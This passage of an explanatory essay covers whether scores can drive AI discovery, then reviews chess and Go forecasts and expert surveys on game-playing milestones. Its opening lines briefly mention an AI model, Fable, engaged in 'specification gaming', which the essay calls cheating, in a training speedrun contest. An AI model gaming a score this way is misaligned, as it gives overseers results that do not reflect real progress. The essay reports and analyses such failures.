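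This kind of cheating is easier to prevent when results can be checked quickly. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. The organisers run each entry 200 times, which is practical because one run takes only seconds. Testing a method like SDPO that many times would take far more computing time. In this contest, Fable introduced new ideas, while earlier models mostly adjusted the length of training.

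### Can most valuable work have a score?

One view is that methods developed for games can extend to science and engineering. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) observes that many scientific problems are hard to solve but easy to evaluate. Proofs, software and plasma control all fit this description. Setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve took at most a few hours on average, and a score can be useful without being exact, as with the pairwise ratings of unfinished proofs. Progress can also be fast once a score exists. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can train other models, the best result rose from 9.9 to 23.2 per cent in about six months, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026).

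The opposing view is that choosing the score is the hard part. The dispute over chip layout is largely about whether a quick estimate measures what designers want, and Green's problem shows that even a perfect proof checker can accept an answer to the wrong question. Strong optimisation also tends to find cases where a high score doesn't serve its purpose, as adversaries did by exploiting KataGo's misjudgment of rings. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, warns that scores can rise gradually by chance without real progress.

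Public records support the first view less than the individual successes suggest. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear acceleration across seven long-running optimisation problems, all with clear scores, although it did find one in mathematical discovery. A clear score is therefore not always enough for rapid progress.

The second view is strongest for work whose purpose is to decide what to pursue. Hubert and colleagues point out that research mathematics involves both solving problems and inventing new concepts, and that it is unclear how a program could learn which ones are interesting. GPT-6 Astra worked out unstated goals in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the designers had given each game a definite goal.

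## Forecasts of game-playing milestones

Games usually have clear results, which makes them useful for testing forecasts as well as programs. The table lists the best-known predictions about chess and Go, and some lesser-known ones.

| Forecaster | Made in | Claim | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1957, published 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
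| John McCarthy | 1968 | A program will beat the chess master David Levy | 1978 | Levy won his bet against this, then lost to a program in 1989 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1990 | A computer will beat the world chess champion | About 1998 | 1997 |
| Piet Hut | 1997 | "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" | 2097 or later | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | Brute-force search will produce a Go program of world-champion strength | 2017 | 2016, by a different method |
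| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | A program will beat a top Go professional without a head start | About 2024 | 2016 |

Simon based his forecast on the speed of recent progress. At the time, one computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several others knew the rudiments of chess, according to the passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Computers took about 40 years to beat the champion, instead of the ten he predicted. No computer has held the title, because only people can compete for it, a restriction Simon had allowed for.

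McCarthy, another pioneer of AI, made his forecast to Levy, who bet £500 against it. Levy saw no point in a formal match before 1977 because the programs were too weak, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In August 1978 he beat CHESS 4.7, the strongest program of the day, by 3½–1½. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* reports that the stake had doubled by then. When Levy lost to Deep Thought in 1989, he had not competed seriously for more than ten years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

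In 1984 a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* dates the shift in attitudes to 1989, when the programs Hitech and Deep Thought beat two respected grandmasters. The University of Alberta's *ComputerChess History*, which is undated but was written before Deep Blue's victory, said that beating Kasparov might take "a few years" but was inevitable.

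Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, gave his estimate to the New York Times soon after that victory, as the reporter recalled in Deccan Herald's *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence*. In the same 1997 Times article, David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search worthless for Go. Coulom was more optimistic in 2014, when his program Crazy Stone had recently beaten a professional of the highest rank after receiving a four-stone head start. He estimated ten years, but AlphaGo took less than two. "It happened faster than I thought," Coulom said in a report by Guess. Fotland called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

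### Hardware, methods and money

One explanation for these errors is that progress in chess tracked improvements in hardware and progress in Go did not. Simon had no trend to extrapolate, but by the 1980s chess programs' ratings were rising as computers got faster. Ken Thompson found that each extra ply of search added roughly 200 rating points to his chess machine Belle. An extra ply takes about six times as much computation, so if computers double in speed every two years, a program gains a ply about every five years, or roughly 40 points a year. Kurzweil extrapolated a similar rate, and his forecast was off by only a year.

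The trend predicted individual matches less well. Levy's 70 per cent score in 1978 implies a lead of about 150 rating points, which programs should have made up in four years on that trend. But he won easily against Cray Blitz in 1984 because he knew how to play against computers. Better software also raised programs' ratings, so Kurzweil's success does not show that faster hardware alone caused the gains.

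Forecasts for Go were wrong mostly because the method changed. In the AlphaGo team's tests, AlphaGo on a single machine was about 960 rating points ahead of Crazy Stone, and running it on the large cluster used to beat Fan Hui added only about 250. But AlphaGo's networks took a lot of computation to train, so hardware mattered more than this comparison suggests.

Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted almost exactly when a computer would beat the best Go players. But he expected a search like Deep Blue's to succeed, and AlphaGo won with neural networks and a different kind of search. A correct date is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster's reasoning was right.

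Investment also helps explain the surprise over Go. IBM took up chess in 1989, once beating the champion seemed within reach, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. A large company can shorten the final stage of progress, which an extrapolation from smaller projects would miss. Lack of interest does not explain the long delay in chess, since ChessBase lists Shannon, Alan Turing, Simon, Newell and McCarthy among the early contributors. The early optimists underestimated how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model, according to the University of Alberta's history, although Deep Blue eventually won without modelling it.

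Researchers may still give too little weight to new methods. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of any one of five inputs. On average, respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. Answers varied widely, and some respondents seem to have misunderstood the question.

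### Why the famous predictions mislead

Simon's and Hut's predictions are famous because they were so wrong. Even if experts' guesses were as often too early as too late, writers would still prefer to quote the most extreme ones. Kurzweil and Hsu predicted dates within about a year of the actual ones and get much less attention. Writers also leave out qualifications, such as Hut's "may be" and Coulom's remark that he did not like to make predictions.

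Lists of failed predictions also leave out pessimistic forecasts that have not yet been proved wrong. A forecast that is too early fails once its date passes, but one that is too late fails only when the event happens. By 1990, Simon had clearly been wrong about chess, but nobody could yet show that a pessimist about Go was wrong.

### What the expert surveys predicted

Surveys avoid much of this bias because the organisers choose the respondents and the wording in advance and keep all the answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 tasks, including eight to do with games. Between 24 and 44 people answered each game question. The table gives the date by which their combined forecast gave each game task a 50 per cent chance of success.

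| Task | 50% date | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players | 2019 | Not by early 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Yes, in 2019 (Pluribus) |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, given a video of the screen | 2022 | Not publicly |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge | Around the start of 2023 | Not by early 2023 |
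| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 2025 | Disputed |
| Explain a machine's moves, in any game it plays well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman" | 2026 | Disputed |
| Play a randomly selected computer game about as well as a novice after less than 10 minutes | 2028 | Not yet, but close for some games |
| Defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 2034 | Not publicly |

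Whether a milestone has been met depends heavily on the task's conditions. Without the limit on training games, the Go task would have been complete before the survey began. Grace and colleagues put Lee Sedol's lifetime total at about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero needed millions. AlphaStar missed both conditions of the StarCraft task because it did not beat the best players and received data about units instead of video.

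Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker, but the task requires only that a program play well enough to win it. The Atari dispute is about what counts as "all" games. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the standard set of 57 games, but Atari's console had hundreds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts Agent57 as a success in 2020, while Levermore (2023) and Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, do not.

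Both count the explanation task as complete, which seems generous given that it covers "any computer game". Even in 2026, Queen's chess explanations scored only 2.8 out of 5 for accuracy. But the task's only criterion is how an explanation feels to a layman, so a convincing wrong answer could pass.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to the task about unfamiliar games, but those games are small and turn-based, not a random sample of computer games. ARC Prize's own forecast about efficiency failed. It now finds that leading models tend either to miss a game's rules or to understand them and play about as efficiently as people.

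Another difficulty is that the survey's respondents estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. A task can therefore be feasible even if nobody has done it.

### How accurate were they?

In early 2023, Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time gives 0.25. The experts scored 0.21 on all 32 tasks. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which tasks AI would achieve first.

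Under Levermore's method, the forecasts for the eight game tasks were 90 per cent for poker, 50 per cent for StarCraft, Angry Birds and the 20-minute Atari task, and 10 per cent for the other four. These add up to 2.8 expected successes, and Levermore counted two. The Brier score for the game tasks alone is 0.20. Levermore counted the explanation task as a success, which is debatable, and counting it as a failure would halve the score to 0.10.

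Simon's optimism and Hut's pessimism were both atypical of these researchers. Levermore judged that game playing had progressed somewhat more slowly than they expected, while writing and programming had progressed faster. This may be partly because the leading laboratories moved much of their effort from games to language models after 2019. If so, the StarCraft forecast may have failed because nobody kept working on the problem, rather than because it was too hard.

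The respondents also may not have had firm views. The combined forecast for the Go task was 17.6 years, but respondents asked directly when the chance would reach 50 per cent gave a median of 8.5 years. The forecasts also depend on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves, which put the full Atari task in 2025. Zhang and colleagues took the medians of the numbers that define the curves and got late 2033 from the same survey.

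Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022. By Alexander's figures, the predicted dates for the eight game tasks were a median of 5.5 years later than in 2016, compared with three years later for all 32 tasks. Respondents expected the poker task to take until 2027, although Pluribus had completed it in 2019. Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, whatever the current date. The game forecasts fit this explanation well, so the good score in 2016 may have been partly luck.

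The 2023 survey drew 2,778 respondents, with about 250 answering for each task, and their forecasts put all the game tasks within ten years. The version of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* published in 2025 compares forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 of them had moved later.

### Diplomacy, NetHack and other recent milestones

None of these surveys covered Diplomacy, NetHack, Minecraft or language models playing chess, so they don't show whether experts expected those results. This is another kind of selection, since a survey can include only milestones that its organisers have thought of.

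Prediction platforms might fill the gap, but most of their AI questions aren't about games. Alexander cites an analysis of 56 resolved AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecasts beat a simple statistical rule, but by a smaller margin than the site's forecasts on all subjects did (0.88 against 1.25 on the analyst's scale). The margin may have been smaller because the AI questions were harder.

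Two forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, resolve at the end of December 2026. In one, Cotra was about 80 per cent confident that an AI would match an average ten-year-old at Pokémon or another video game of similar difficulty. The terms exclude special training for the game and allow no more help than Claude had in its Pokémon runs. GPT-6 Astra's wins at NetHack and Portal suggest that this forecast has probably come true, although a strict judge could object to the tools the model used.

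Cotra was about equally confident that no AI would match a top player's win rate in Slay the Spire 2 after learning the game as a person would. AlphaDefect's 80 per cent win rate there does not count against this forecast, which requires a general-purpose system rather than a specialised program. With less than four weeks left, the forecast looks likely to hold, since the best language models still win at most a fifth of their runs at Slay the Spire's hardest setting.
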